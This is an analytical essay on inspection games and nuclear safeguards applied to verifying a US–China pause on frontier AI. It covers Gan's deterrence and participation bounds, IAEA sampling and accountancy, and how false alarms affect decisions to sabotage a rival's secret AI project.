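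Dresher's model allows only one violation, while von Stengel's allows several with different rewards, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material in which the last theft completes a bomb. An inspector usually doesn't know which violations it has missed. But if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward, the inspector doesn't need to know, because the best inspection rate depends only on how many periods and inspections remain.

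With three periods and one inspection, for example, the inspector inspects in the first period with probability 1/4, whatever the rival plans. A rival that can violate once has an expected payoff of 1/2, and one that gains 1 from each of two violations has an expected payoff of 3/4. If the rival gains only from the second violation, its expected payoff is 1/4, even though the model in that case has no penalty for being caught at the first. A secret AI project that yields nothing until it has run undetected for several periods resembles this last case, which is somewhat encouraging for the inspector.

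### Playing for time

Unlike a nuclear test, which is over in an instant, a secret data center keeps running, and each further month without discovery may benefit its owner. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) models this kind of ongoing violation. The violator gains a fixed amount for every month it stays undetected and incurs a fixed penalty on discovery. The inspector carries out thorough inspections at the start and end of the year, and the final one finds any violation. The inspector also makes one or more interim visits, each with probability d of finding an ongoing violation.

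Take a single interim visit, and leave out false alarms. A rival that can see the inspectors come and go has two sensible times to start, at the beginning of the year or just after the visit. Suppose that the visit comes after a fraction x of the year. A violation that began at once lasts for x if the visit finds it and for the whole year if it doesn't, an average of dx + (1 − d). A violation that began just after the visit lasts for 1 − x. The inspector does best to make these equal, which gives

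**x = d/(1 + d)**, and an average undetected time of **1/(1 + d)** of a year.

With d = 0.9, the visit comes after 5.7 months and a violation lasts 6.3 months on average. The rival complies if the penalty outweighs 6.3 months of gains. In this model, the inspector doesn't need to randomize, and the treaty could state the date of the visit, because surprise doesn't help against a rival that can wait for the inspectors to leave.

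Surprise does help if the rival can't see the inspection. Avenhaus and Krieger present Diamond's 1982 model, developed partly with equipment failures in mind, in which both sides fix their plans at the start. The inspector chooses a random moment within the first 63 percent of the year. If inspections are perfect, a single unseen check reduces the average undetected time to 1/e of a year, or 4.4 months, compared with six months for a visible one. This is a second advantage of satellites and spies, though an unreliable source could easily cancel it out.

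False alarms weaken deterrence here. If an interim visit can lead to a false accusation that harms a compliant party, the penalty for real violations has to be higher to keep that party compliant. A party that has already started to violate can no longer be falsely accused, so the risk of a false accusation makes complying less attractive.

Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish games of this kind, in which earlier detection is always better, from "critical time" games, in which the inspector wins only by detecting the violation before a deadline. Nuclear safeguards use both ideas. For a threat of sabotage, the deadline is the end of the response window, and a short average detection time does not guarantee meeting it. An inspectorate that finds violations after three weeks on average may find many of them after five, too late for a four-week window. Inspections that never miss a violation would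 have to take place every four weeks, or 13 times a year, to be sure of meeting that deadline, and imperfect inspections would have to be more frequent.

### A pause in which the window shrinks

The games above take the deadline as given. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, derives one from a model of AI progress in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) and asks how much monitoring it requires. *Agreements Have a Clock* responds to proposals such as Plan A of the AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China pause frontier AI development from 2035 to 2040 while inspectors count chips and audit data centers. The violation in Gan's model is a breakout, in which one country secretly resumes research on more capable AI while the other keeps to the pause. The other country responds by resuming its own research, so the model contains no sabotage.

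In the main example, a leader and a follower begin a 36-month pause with the follower six months behind. If the follower breaks out, it advances by doing its own research and by picking up methods the leader has already developed, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month and at first supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress, but it fades as the gap narrows because there is less left to copy. The follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, which is twice its original lag.

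These 12 months are the response window at the start of the pause, if the leader can restart as soon as it learns of the breakout. Any delay in restarting shortens the window by the same amount.

The window shrinks because the pause stops research on more capable AI but lets both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root, so the research a country could do doubles every year. A follower that breaks out late in the pause has the same gap to close as one that breaks out early, but many more chips. It needs 8.61 months to catch up if it breaks out at month 12, and 5.74 months if it breaks out at month 24. Comparing the two countries' AI systems during the pause would show no change. A treaty that also froze the number of chips would remove this cause, but inspectors would have to verify the freeze.

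### The monitoring needed and the monitoring affordable

Each country can keep to the pause or advance. In Gan's illustrative payoffs, survival is worth 1 to a country and control over the future is worth another 4. The two countries share that control equally unless only one of them advances. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

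Mutual restraint then gives each country 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, and a race gives each 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. If one country advances and the other does not respond, the first gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 and the second gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. Both countries prefer mutual restraint to a race, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing, no matter what the other does.

Monitoring produces findings at a rate of m per month, so the chance of discovering a breakout within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). After a discovery the other country restarts, since a race at 1.0 is better for it than waiting at 0.6, and the violator ends up with 1.0 as well. A country that breaks out therefore gets 3.2 if nobody discovers it in time and 1.0 if somebody does. Compliance is at least as good as this gamble when

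e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0, which gives **m ≥ ξ/w**, with ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383.

The quantity ξ measures how tempting a breakout is. The deterrence bound is the minimum rate of findings needed to deter one. Because the window w is in the bound's denominator, halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. With a 12-month window, the bound is 0.0319 findings per month. At that rate, a violation would go undetected for 31 months on average, and the chance of finding it within the window is only about 32 percent.

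A 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter the violator, who has about twice as much to lose as to gain. This minimum is given by the same formula as in the one-period game, g/(g + b). A successful breakout raises the violator's payoff from 2.5 to 3.2, so g = 0.7. A discovered one lowers it from 2.5 to 1.0, so b = 1.5. The minimum is therefore 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent.

The other limit is what the countries are willing to pay. Each pays 27m for monitoring and joins only if what remains is better than a race. Since the agreement is worth 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 to each country before this cost, m can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. This is the participation bound. An agreement is possible only while the monitoring needed to deter is no more than the monitoring both sides will pay for. The two bounds meet at a window of 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. Gan's figures show the window approaching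 that point:

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

In this example, the last column falls below the race payoff of 1.0 at month 18.9, a little over halfway through the three-year pause. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would be so burdensome that the countries would rather race.

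### Slower responses and closer rivals

The date depends heavily on the inputs. In each row below, Gan changes one input and keeps the others fixed.

| Change to the example | Last month at which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
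| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

The example stops applying at the 31.8 in the second row, because the pause would then end before a new breakout could succeed. The window shrinks by only about a quarter of a month per month, so each month of delay in responding takes one month off the window and about four months off the life of the agreement.

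Rivals that are closer in capability have less time to detect a violation and respond. If the follower had as many chips as the leader but still started six months behind, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it would require about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement could begin at the original price of monitoring, but one could at half that price. If the two countries are also equal in capability, a breakout puts the violator ahead at once, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead is not decisive. Cooperation is supportable until month 12.4 if it takes a 12-month lead to decide the contest, but is never supportable if six months are enough.

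This matters for the United States and China because the follower in the main example is very weak. Its own research produces only as much as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would, and it depends on diffusion for the rest. A real rival with more compute would have a window shorter than 12 months, other things being equal. Month 18.9 therefore looks optimistic for the United States and China, which both have large AI industries.

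### What the model assumes

Gan presents the payoffs and the monitoring cost as illustrations rather than estimates, and the result is quite sensitive to them. With a 12-month window, the most monitoring that both countries would accept detects a breakout 49 percent of the time. That deters a breakout only if success would gain the violator less than 1.42. Gan sets this gain at 0.7, so a gain about twice as large would rule out an agreement from the first day. Anyone who thinks superintelligence would bring lasting dominance probably thinks the gain is larger than that.

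Monitoring in the model never detects a breakout that isn't happening, so more monitoring has no drawback except its cost. If false findings were possible, a higher m would also mean more mistaken restarts, and complying would be worth less to both sides. Gan acknowledges that including false findings would require a richer model and that they could make agreement harder.

The countries also pay for monitoring up front, so neither can save money by quietly skipping inspections after the other has decided to comply. In the previous section's terms, the model assumes commitment. Even with this assumption, it shows only that cooperation can be an equilibrium. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because a country that expects the other to advance does better by advancing too.

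The analysis also assumes that the window closes when the follower catches up with the leader's frozen systems, as if the leader had then lost. But in the main example, a leader that noticed nothing and restarted on schedule would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. This is because the follower can no longer copy once it is ahead, and its own research is slow. The deadline is right only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it before the leader recovered.

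The threat to restart may not be credible either, because a country that takes the danger of racing seriously can find it harder to threaten a race. The 40 percent risk from a race is much lower than the 80 percent risk of catastrophe from a full-speed race in the scenario that supplies the rest of the model. When Gan puts the scenario's risks into the game, a leader that discovers a breakout at the start of the pause prefers to keep waiting, because joining a race would be too dangerous. No amount of monitoring can then deter a breakout. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation can be supported only from then until month 10.4.

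### Deterring a breakout and preventing one

At the deterrence bound, a country that broke out anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. This does no harm in the model, because a country that understands its own interests doesn't break out. But it matters if the country's leaders misjudge the odds, value a lead more than the other side supposed, or don't control everyone who could start a secret program.

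Preventing a breakout, meaning making an attempt unlikely to succeed, takes much more monitoring than deterring one. Holding the chance of success to 5 percent requires e^(−mw) ≤ 0.05, so m must be at least ln(20)/w. With a 12-month window, this is about 0.25 findings per month, nearly eight times the rate that deters and about 4.5 times the highest rate the two countries would pay for. At Gan's price, it would cost each country 6.7, while the agreement is worth only 1.5 more than a race. The price of monitoring would have to fall by 78 percent to make this rate affordable, and by more later on, since the required rate rises to 0.52 by month 24.

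A state that monitors just enough to deter relies on its estimate of the rival's gains and losses. If it monitors enough to prevent, it can get that estimate wrong and still be fairly safe, because the higher rate is calculated without it. Little is known about how much a government would value a lead in AI, so the lower rate seems to leave little margin for error when so much depends on the threat.

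### Sabotage in place of a resumed race

Suppose instead that discovery leads to sabotage, and that successful sabotage leaves the violator with 0 rather than the 1.0 it would get from a race. In the terms of the one-period game, b rises from 1.5 to 2.5 while g stays at 0.7, so the required chance of detection falls from 32 percent to 0.7/3.2, or about 22 percent. With a 12-month window, a rate of 0.0206 findings per month would be enough.

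If refusing the agreement still meant a race, the participation bound would not change, and the agreement could survive a window as short as 4.4 months instead of 6.9. Cooperation could then be sustained until about month 30 rather than month 18.9, according to Gan's figures for catch-up time. So the harsher response could add almost a year to the agreement without any improvement in monitoring.

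That calculation assumes that sabotage is immediate and always works. If it works only 80 percent of the time, and failure leaves the violator with the full 3.2, detection has to reach 27 percent and the date moves back to about month 24. Sabotage is also less useful for prevention than for deterrence. If one attempt in five fails and the threatening state has no other response, at least 20 percent of breakouts will succeed, however good the monitoring is.

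As before, the violator must also believe that the other state would order the sabotage. If that state would otherwise do nothing, the threat deters better than a guaranteed return to racing only when the chance of the order, multiplied by the chance that the sabotage works, exceeds 69 percent. If sabotage works 80 percent of the time, the order must be more than 86 percent likely.

Whether a state would order sabotage depends on how much it would lose by doing so. Suppose a successful attack gave the attacker the same payoff as the agreement, 2.5, minus K, its loss from sabotage, including from retaliation. If success were certain, the attacker would prefer sabotage to waiting if K was below 1.9, and to a resumed race if K was below 1.5. Sabotage shuts down a dangerous project, whereas resuming the race adds a second one, so a state too afraid of a race to resume it might still be willing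 to attack. But retaliation by a nuclear-armed rival could easily push K above either figure.

The assumption that all findings are true also becomes harder to accept. If a country learns that it acted on a false report, it can stop research it had restarted, but it can't undo the destruction of a compliant rival's data center.

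## How nuclear safeguards turn detection into numbers

The models so far take the detection probability as given. In practice, an inspectorate has to produce it by deciding what counts as a violation, how soon a violation must be found and how many things to check. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has done this for decades. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept its inspections, known as safeguards, to show that they are not diverting civilian uranium or plutonium to make bombs. Inspectors call this diversion.

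### How much, how soon and how likely

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb, if it had already built and tested everything else. This is close to what earlier sections called the response window. A timeliness goal is how soon inspectors should detect the diversion. The timeliness goals below come from Lyman's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005), and the other figures come from the glossary. Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and highly enriched uranium contains at least 20 percent of it.

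| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxide or another unirradiated compound | The same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in irradiated reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

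Meeting the goals does not guarantee detection in time. A state that diverted plutonium metal could finish shaping it in ten days, so detection at the one-month limit would come almost three weeks too late. The conversion time leaves out transport and final assembly, which would give the inspector a little longer. Lyman adds that the IAEA may relax the goals in states where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear activity.

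The IAEA has also loosened its definition of detection time. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Unsafeguardable*, the agency previously defined it as the maximum time that may pass between a diversion and its detection. The current glossary defines it as an estimate of the time available, used to plan how often to inspect.

Inspectors commonly choose among three levels of detection probability: 20 percent (low), 50 percent (medium) and 90 percent (high). In the sabotage example from the one-period game, deterrence needed a detection probability of at least 62.5 percent, so only the high level could deter that rival. The IAEA sets its levels without estimating what any particular government would gain or lose. Its older inspection rules depended on the type and amount of material and ignored differences between states. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution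 of arms control verification resources* (2011) also aims for objectivity, but it starts from deterrence and uses a game with many players to work out how an inspectorate should divide its effort among states.

### How many cans to check

If a store holds 200 sealed cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, an operator who wants 8 kg has to empty at least four and replace the contents with something that looks the same. An inspector can't open every can, so they pick some at random.

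Let N be the number of cans, D the number of false ones and n the number that the inspector checks. Any given false can escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N, so all D of them escape with probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. If the inspector wants to find at least one with probability G, the chance that they all escape must be 1 − G:

(1 − n/N)^D = 1 − G, which gives **n = N(1 − (1 − G)^(1/D))**.

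The IAEA uses this formula and rounds the answer up. For a 90 percent chance of finding one of four empty cans among 200, it gives 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) = 87.5, so the inspector checks 88. The medium level takes 32 checks and the low level 11. The formula is approximate because each can the inspector opens slightly changes the odds for the rest, but it is close, since the exact chance with 88 checks is 90.4 percent.

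For a given number of false cans, the inspector has to open the same share of the store whatever its size, so large stores take many checks. Detecting four false cans among 2,000 takes 876 checks. The same problem arises with AI chips, because a large data center holds hundreds of thousands of them.

The answer also depends heavily on the significant quantity. Some critics think 8 kg is too high, because an advanced weapon might need only 2 or 3 kg. If the IAEA lowered the figure to 2 kg, the operator would have to empty only one can, and the inspector would have to check 180 of the 200 cans.

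But the operator could also get 8 kg by taking a tenth of the plutonium from each of 40 cans. With 40 false cans in the store, 12 checks are enough, provided that the inspector's instrument can reliably detect a 10 percent shortage. The inspector is more likely to check one of these cans than one of four empty ones, but less likely to recognize the shortage. If the inspector relied on a quick, crude test, the operator would skim a little from many cans. If the inspector made only slow, precise measurements, there would be time for just a few, and the operator would do better to empty four cans. The IAEA therefore plans for large, partial and small shortages at once, with quick tests on many items and precise ones on a few.

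### Material that nobody can count

Sampling works for cans, fuel rods and other separate items. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium, which spends much of its time as a liquid in tanks and pipes. There the inspectors rely on material accountancy, which resembles a bank audit. They work out how much plutonium the plant should contain and compare this with how much it measures:

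**Material unaccounted for = starting inventory + additions − removals − ending inventory**

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, takes in 7,500 kg, ships out 7,450 kg and measures 530 kg at the end. It should have 550 kg, so 20 kg are unaccounted for, enough for two bombs. Any figure other than zero would need an explanation in a store of sealed cans, but a plant that handles liquids and powders rarely gets zero, because every measurement contains some error and some material sticks to the equipment. The figure can even be negative, when the plant measures more plutonium than it should have.

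Whether a 20 kg shortfall is alarming depends on the size of the usual error. For a plutonium reprocessing plant, the IAEA expects the error to have a standard deviation of 1 percent of throughput. That is 75 kg on a throughput of 7,500 kg, so a 20 kg shortfall would be unremarkable.

The inspector needs a rule for when to raise the alarm. If the errors follow a bell curve, a threshold of 123 kg (1.645 standard deviations) produces a false alarm in 5 percent of years when nothing is diverted. Raising the threshold to 174 kg reduces false alarms to 1 percent, which the IAEA gives as a typical setting, but the inspector then misses more diversions.

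| Plutonium diverted in a year | Chance of an alarm, threshold 123 kg | Chance of an alarm, threshold 174 kg |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1% |
| 8 kg | 6% | 1.3% |
| 75 kg | 26% | 9% |
| 123 kg | 50% | 25% |
| 247 kg | 95% | 83% |

Moving the threshold can reduce missed diversions or false alarms, but not both. To catch a diversion of 8 kg 95 percent of the time, the inspector would have to set the threshold so low that the alarm also sounded in 94 percent of years without a diversion.

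### Miller's calculation and the replies

In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this calculation for Rokkasho, a large reprocessing plant planned in Japan. According to Lyman, Miller estimated that the smallest diversion accountancy could be expected to detect was 246 kg of plutonium a year, more than 30 significant quantities. "Expected to detect" here meant a 95 percent chance of detection with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. To meet that standard, the diversion must be at least 3.29 standard deviations (twice 1.645).

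The arithmetic is right. A figure of 246 kg implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg. Nakhleh (1997), in *Addressing the Implications of the Japanese Fuel Cycle Through Transparency*, puts the throughput at about 8,000 kg, which would raise the figure to 263 kg. Lyman is slightly off, however, in writing that a diversion would have to exceed 246 kg before anyone could be 95 percent certain of it, because the alarm would already sound at a measured shortfall of 123 kg. Even so, a diversion of 8 kg would set off the alarm barely more often than no diversion at all. The Wisconsin Project's *Proposed Nuclear Trade Agreement with Japan* quotes a similar concern from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that 200 to 300 kg a year could remain unaccounted for.

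Some safeguards specialists thought in 1990 that plants could measure better than Miller assumed. They considered an error of about 0.3 percent realistic, which would cut the smallest detectable diversion to 74 kg. Detecting a diversion of 8 kg would require an error of about 0.03 percent. Lyman found that the IAEA's expected error was still 1 percent in 2001, and the 2022 glossary gives the same figure.

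Another reply is to balance the books more often, which is called near-real-time accountancy. The plant handles about 150 kg in a week, and 1 percent of that is 1.5 kg, so an inspector could expect to detect the removal of 5 kg within the week. Miller accepted that weekly inventories could in principle reveal a sudden diversion of 8 kg. But emptying, cleaning and measuring a large plant takes about a week, so the operator has to estimate what is in the tanks and pipes while the plant is running, which adds error.

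Perhaps the best reply is that inspectors have other evidence besides accountancy. Diverted plutonium has to leave the plant, and inspectors use cameras, seals and detailed knowledge of the plant's design to watch the possible exits. Near the start of the process, 8 kg of plutonium would be hard to carry off unnoticed because it is dissolved in about 4,000 liters of intensely radioactive liquid. It would be easier near the end, when the same amount fits in 30 to 40 liters.

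The record of plants supports Miller more than it supports the replies. In 2005 the operators of Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, discovered a leak of solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. The leak had gone on for eight months before anyone noticed a discrepancy, although the company and European inspectors had reported in 2001 that near-real-time accountancy was fully operational there. The plant's accounting department did notice the problem before the safety staff.

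By 1994, 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, apparently stuck inside the equipment. The instrument that measured it in place had an error of about 15 percent, or 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out that a bomb's worth was missing. The operator resisted cutting the equipment open until the shortfall became public. Two years and $100 million later, it announced that less than 10 kg remained unaccounted for. In both cases most of the plutonium seems to have been inside the plant all along, but finding that out took far longer than the one-month goal allows.

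These countries were also cooperative. Lyman points out that the developers of Rokkasho's safeguards said the most important factor in their success was "open and full cooperation" among the operator, Japan and the IAEA. A state under threat of sabotage would be unlikely to cooperate so fully.

### A violator who knows the test

Unlike a leak, a violator can choose a pattern of theft that exploits the weaknesses of the inspector's statistical test, so the analysis has to use game theory to account for that choice.

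Suppose the plant balances its books in each of 50 weeks, with an independent error of 1.5 kg each time. If each weekly test had a 5 percent false alarm rate, there would be at least one false alarm in 92 percent of years when nothing is taken. To reduce this to 5 percent of years, the inspector has to cut the false alarm rate of each test to about 0.1 percent. The inspector would still catch a violator who takes 8 kg in a single week 99 percent of the time. But a violator who spreads the 8 kg over the year, taking 160 grams every week, sets off an alarm in only 7 percent of years.

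The inspector can respond by adding the weekly figures together. To see why this is the right response, let m₁, m₂ and so on be the amounts taken in each week, and σ the weekly error. An inspector who knew the pattern would give the most weight to the weeks with the largest thefts. The strength of the evidence, measured in standard deviations, would then be

**√(m₁² + m₂² + … + m₅₀²)/σ**.

For a fixed total, this is smallest when all the amounts are equal, so the violator spreads the theft evenly. The inspector then has no reason to weight one week more than another and adds up the weekly figures. Only the total then matters, and the violator gains nothing by changing the pattern, so this is an equilibrium.

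Spreading the theft reduces the evidence from 5.3 standard deviations to 0.75. With a 5 percent false alarm rate, adding up the year's figures has a 19 percent chance of detecting the missing 8 kg. This is better than 7 percent, but hardly a deterrent. The 19 percent figure also depends on the errors being independent. If a badly calibrated instrument reads high every week, the errors accumulate instead of canceling out. At worst the total error is again 75 kg, and the chance of an alarm falls to 6 percent.

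The annual balance is also only ready at the end of the year, which is too late if the goal is to detect a diversion within one month. At each plant, the IAEA therefore uses the annual balance to look for slow diversion and interim inspections to look for sudden diversion. Inspectors who put all their effort into detecting one kind would encourage the other.

### From test bans to intrusive treaties

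Researchers took some time to combine statistics and game theory in this way. *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides the history into three phases. In the first, from about 1961 to 1968, models such as Dresher's dealt with a nuclear test ban, while governments argued over how many inspections a year it should allow. The modelers focused on the strategic question of when to use a scarce inspection and paid less attention to errors in the data.

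The Non-Proliferation Treaty began the second phase in 1968. Inspectors now had to draw conclusions from thousands of imperfect measurements, so the models needed statistical decision theory as well. Avenhaus and Canty's book *Compliance Quantified* (1996) belongs to this tradition.

The third phase began around 1985, with more intrusive agreements such as the INF Treaty and, later, the treaties on conventional forces in Europe and chemical weapons. Avenhaus and colleagues also attribute this phase to what many saw as failures of the Non-Proliferation Treaty system in Iraq and North Korea. Researchers turned to the connection between the technical and political sides of verification, which earlier models had mostly left out.

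### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. IAEA inspectors checked the material that it declared. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly building equipment to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, and it separated plutonium on a laboratory scale at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research center. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors extraordinary powers to search the country, and they uncovered the program. Without the war, Iraq could have produced enough highly enriched uranium for weapons within a few years. (In 2003 governments made the opposite mistake about Iraq.)

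Better sampling or more precise accountancy would not have helped, because the formulas apply only to material inspectors know about. The IAEA had not taken on the task of searching for undeclared facilities before the war.

A violator can choose whichever of the two routes has the lower chance of detection, so deterrence depends on that lower chance. Suppose that inspectors would detect a diversion from a declared store 90 percent of the time and a secret plant 10 percent of the time. A state that cares only about avoiding detection builds the secret plant, and raising the 90 percent to 99 would not change its choice.

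Safeguards on declared material are still useful because they force a violator onto a slower and more expensive route. Iraq had to build its own enrichment industry, which takes years and many people and gives spies and satellites more to find. If inspectors stopped visiting declared stores, a state could skip that work and take the material.

### Surprise visits and wider access

Short-notice inspections can improve the odds of detecting a violation at sites that inspectors already know about, such as gas centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium in fast-spinning cylinders. Most of these plants make low-enriched fuel for power stations, but an operator could rearrange the pipes to make weapons material, and a suitable arrangement reaches steady production in about a day. In the early 1980s, the countries with this technology agreed on four to twelve unannounced inspections a year at plants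 up to a certain size. The operator would have to let inspectors into the centrifuge halls within two hours, which is long enough to hide commercial secrets but probably too short to remove the evidence of a violation.

If the visits happen at random times and each one would detect any violation in progress, twelve a year would catch a month-long violation 65 percent of the time, and four would catch it 29 percent of the time. Twelve visits a year would catch a three-month violation 97 percent of the time.

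Seven years after the agreement, inspectors in Britain and Japan were only beginning to use the measuring equipment, and the Dutch and German operators were still studying it. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay on what AI verification can learn from nuclear weapons, Panda and James McKeon (2026) argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political rather than technical. The delay in centrifuge inspections seems to support this, since the technique had already worked in trials.

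For undeclared sites, inspectors needed more information and wider access. In 1993 the IAEA began a review called Programme 93+2, which Nakhleh describes as a response to the discoveries in Iraq. The review recommended earlier information about new facilities, fuller declarations and environmental sampling, which can pick up traces of nuclear work. Some of these measures needed new legal authority, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol that states could sign to grant that authority.

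The protocol has made a difference, but it is far from guaranteeing that inspectors will find undeclared activity. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force that year. The IAEA concluded for only 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material. Even the stronger conclusion means that the agency found no indication of undeclared activity in the information it had, which is weaker evidence than a search of the country would provide. Lyman notes that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the protocol would not ensure the discovery of every undeclared site.

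The chance of finding a secret plant has to be estimated from judgments about how large the plant would be, what traces it would leave and how hard anyone is looking. No formula like the sampling rule gives this chance, because the rule requires a list of N items to draw from, and nobody has a list of all the buildings where a secret plant might be.

Sabotage can also force the attacker to search for material that inspectors could previously count, which is a harder task. After the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, Sokolski (2025), in *IAEA Inspections and Safegaurds*, wrote that outsiders wanted to know where all of Iran's enriched uranium and centrifuges were, and whether Iran would grant inspectors full access to its declared sites. Accountancy depends on a known starting inventory and on permission to measure what is left, and an attack can take away both.

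## Acting on a signal that may be wrong

An inspector who mistakes a measurement error for a plutonium shortfall causes some trouble for a plant operator, but a state that responds to a false alarm with sabotage destroys the property of a rival that kept the rule. A threat of sabotage therefore depends on how sure a state has to be before it attacks, and on what its rival expects it to do when it is unsure.

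### What happens after detection

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, when most of the debate was about how to detect secret nuclear tests. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), his RAND study behind the article, argues that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. A violator can deal with the response as well as the evidence. It may scare the injured country out of reacting, find a way around the reaction, or simply put up with it, according to the passages quoted in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (Roberts, 2001).

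Iklé expected little from world opinion, because memories are short, and doubted that political and economic sanctions would work without military ones. He divided military responses into two kinds. Restorative measures create the situation that would have existed without the agreement, for instance by resuming the tests it banned. Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than that, but they also leave the injured country with higher military spending and a more dangerous arms race.

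He summed up a cheater's view of restorative measures as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The one-period game gives the same result. If the response only takes away the violator's gain, b is zero, and the required chance of stopping a violation, g/(g + b), is 100 percent. Gan's threat to resume an AI race can deter at a much lower chance only because the race is dangerous for everyone, so it leaves the violator worse off than the agreement did.

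Iklé also wanted evidence that the public would accept as authoritative and impartial, since a democracy needs public support to bear the burden of a response. Roberts found forty years later that American evidence often did not meet this standard. The Reagan administration failed to convince many allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after attacks on two of its embassies in Africa, and could not persuade critics that the plant had been involved in weapons work. Roberts adds that other countries may find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in a punishment.

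### How sure a state has to be

In the one-period game, the inspector never received a false alarm. Now suppose that it can, and let π be the probability it assigns, after an alarm, to the rival having committed a violation. As before, the inspector loses L if it leaves a violation unanswered, and it loses K if it attempts sabotage, which works with probability s. If it sabotages a rival that complied, it loses a further W, which covers harms such as losing allies and not being believed when it next accuses someone.

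An attack costs K for certain, and W as well if the rival was innocent. If the rival was guilty, the attack saves the inspector sL on average. Attacking is therefore better than waiting when

π·sL > K + (1 − π)·W, which gives **π > (K + W)/(sL + W)**.

With the same invented figures as before (L = 100, s = 0.8 and K = 20) and W = 60, the inspector has to be more than 80/140, or 57 percent, sure before it attacks. The threshold would fall to 25 percent if mistakes did no extra harm (W = 0) and rise to 79 percent if W were 200.

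How sure the inspector is of a violation after an alarm depends on how likely it thought a violation was beforehand. Suppose it initially puts the chance at 5.6 percent, the violation rate in the original example. The monitoring detects 90 percent of violations and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of periods in which the rival complies. Out of 1,000 periods, the 56 with a violation would produce 50 true alarms, and the other 944 would produce 47 false ones. Only about 52 percent of alarms would be true, so the inspector should not attack. If the false alarm rate were 1 percent, only nine alarms would be false, the inspector's belief after an alarm would rise to 84 percent, and it should attack.

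Better detection would help much less than this. With a false alarm rate of 5 percent, monitoring that never missed a violation would raise the belief from 52 percent to only 54 percent. How strongly an alarm supports the belief depends on the ratio of the detection probability to the false alarm rate. An inspector that already detects 90 percent of violations can raise this ratio much more by cutting false alarms than by detecting more violations.

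A second source could resolve most of the doubt. If a spy and a satellite each had these error rates and erred independently, alarms from both would raise the belief to 95 percent, while an alarm from only one would leave it at about 10 percent. But waiting for the second source uses up part of the response window, and the errors may not be independent, because one large purchase of chips could mislead both sources.

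The error rates are also much less certain for AI than for plutonium, which inspectors have measured for decades. Arnold's imagined misreading of Chinese chip purchases would be a false alarm, but nobody knows how often such misreadings would happen.

### Why deterrence makes alarms less believable

Successful deterrence makes an alarm weaker evidence of a violation. If the threat of sabotage reduced the chance of a violation to 1 percent, an alarm would be correct only 48 percent of the time, even with the lower false alarm rate. The inspector would not act on such an alarm, and a rival that understood this would no longer fear one.

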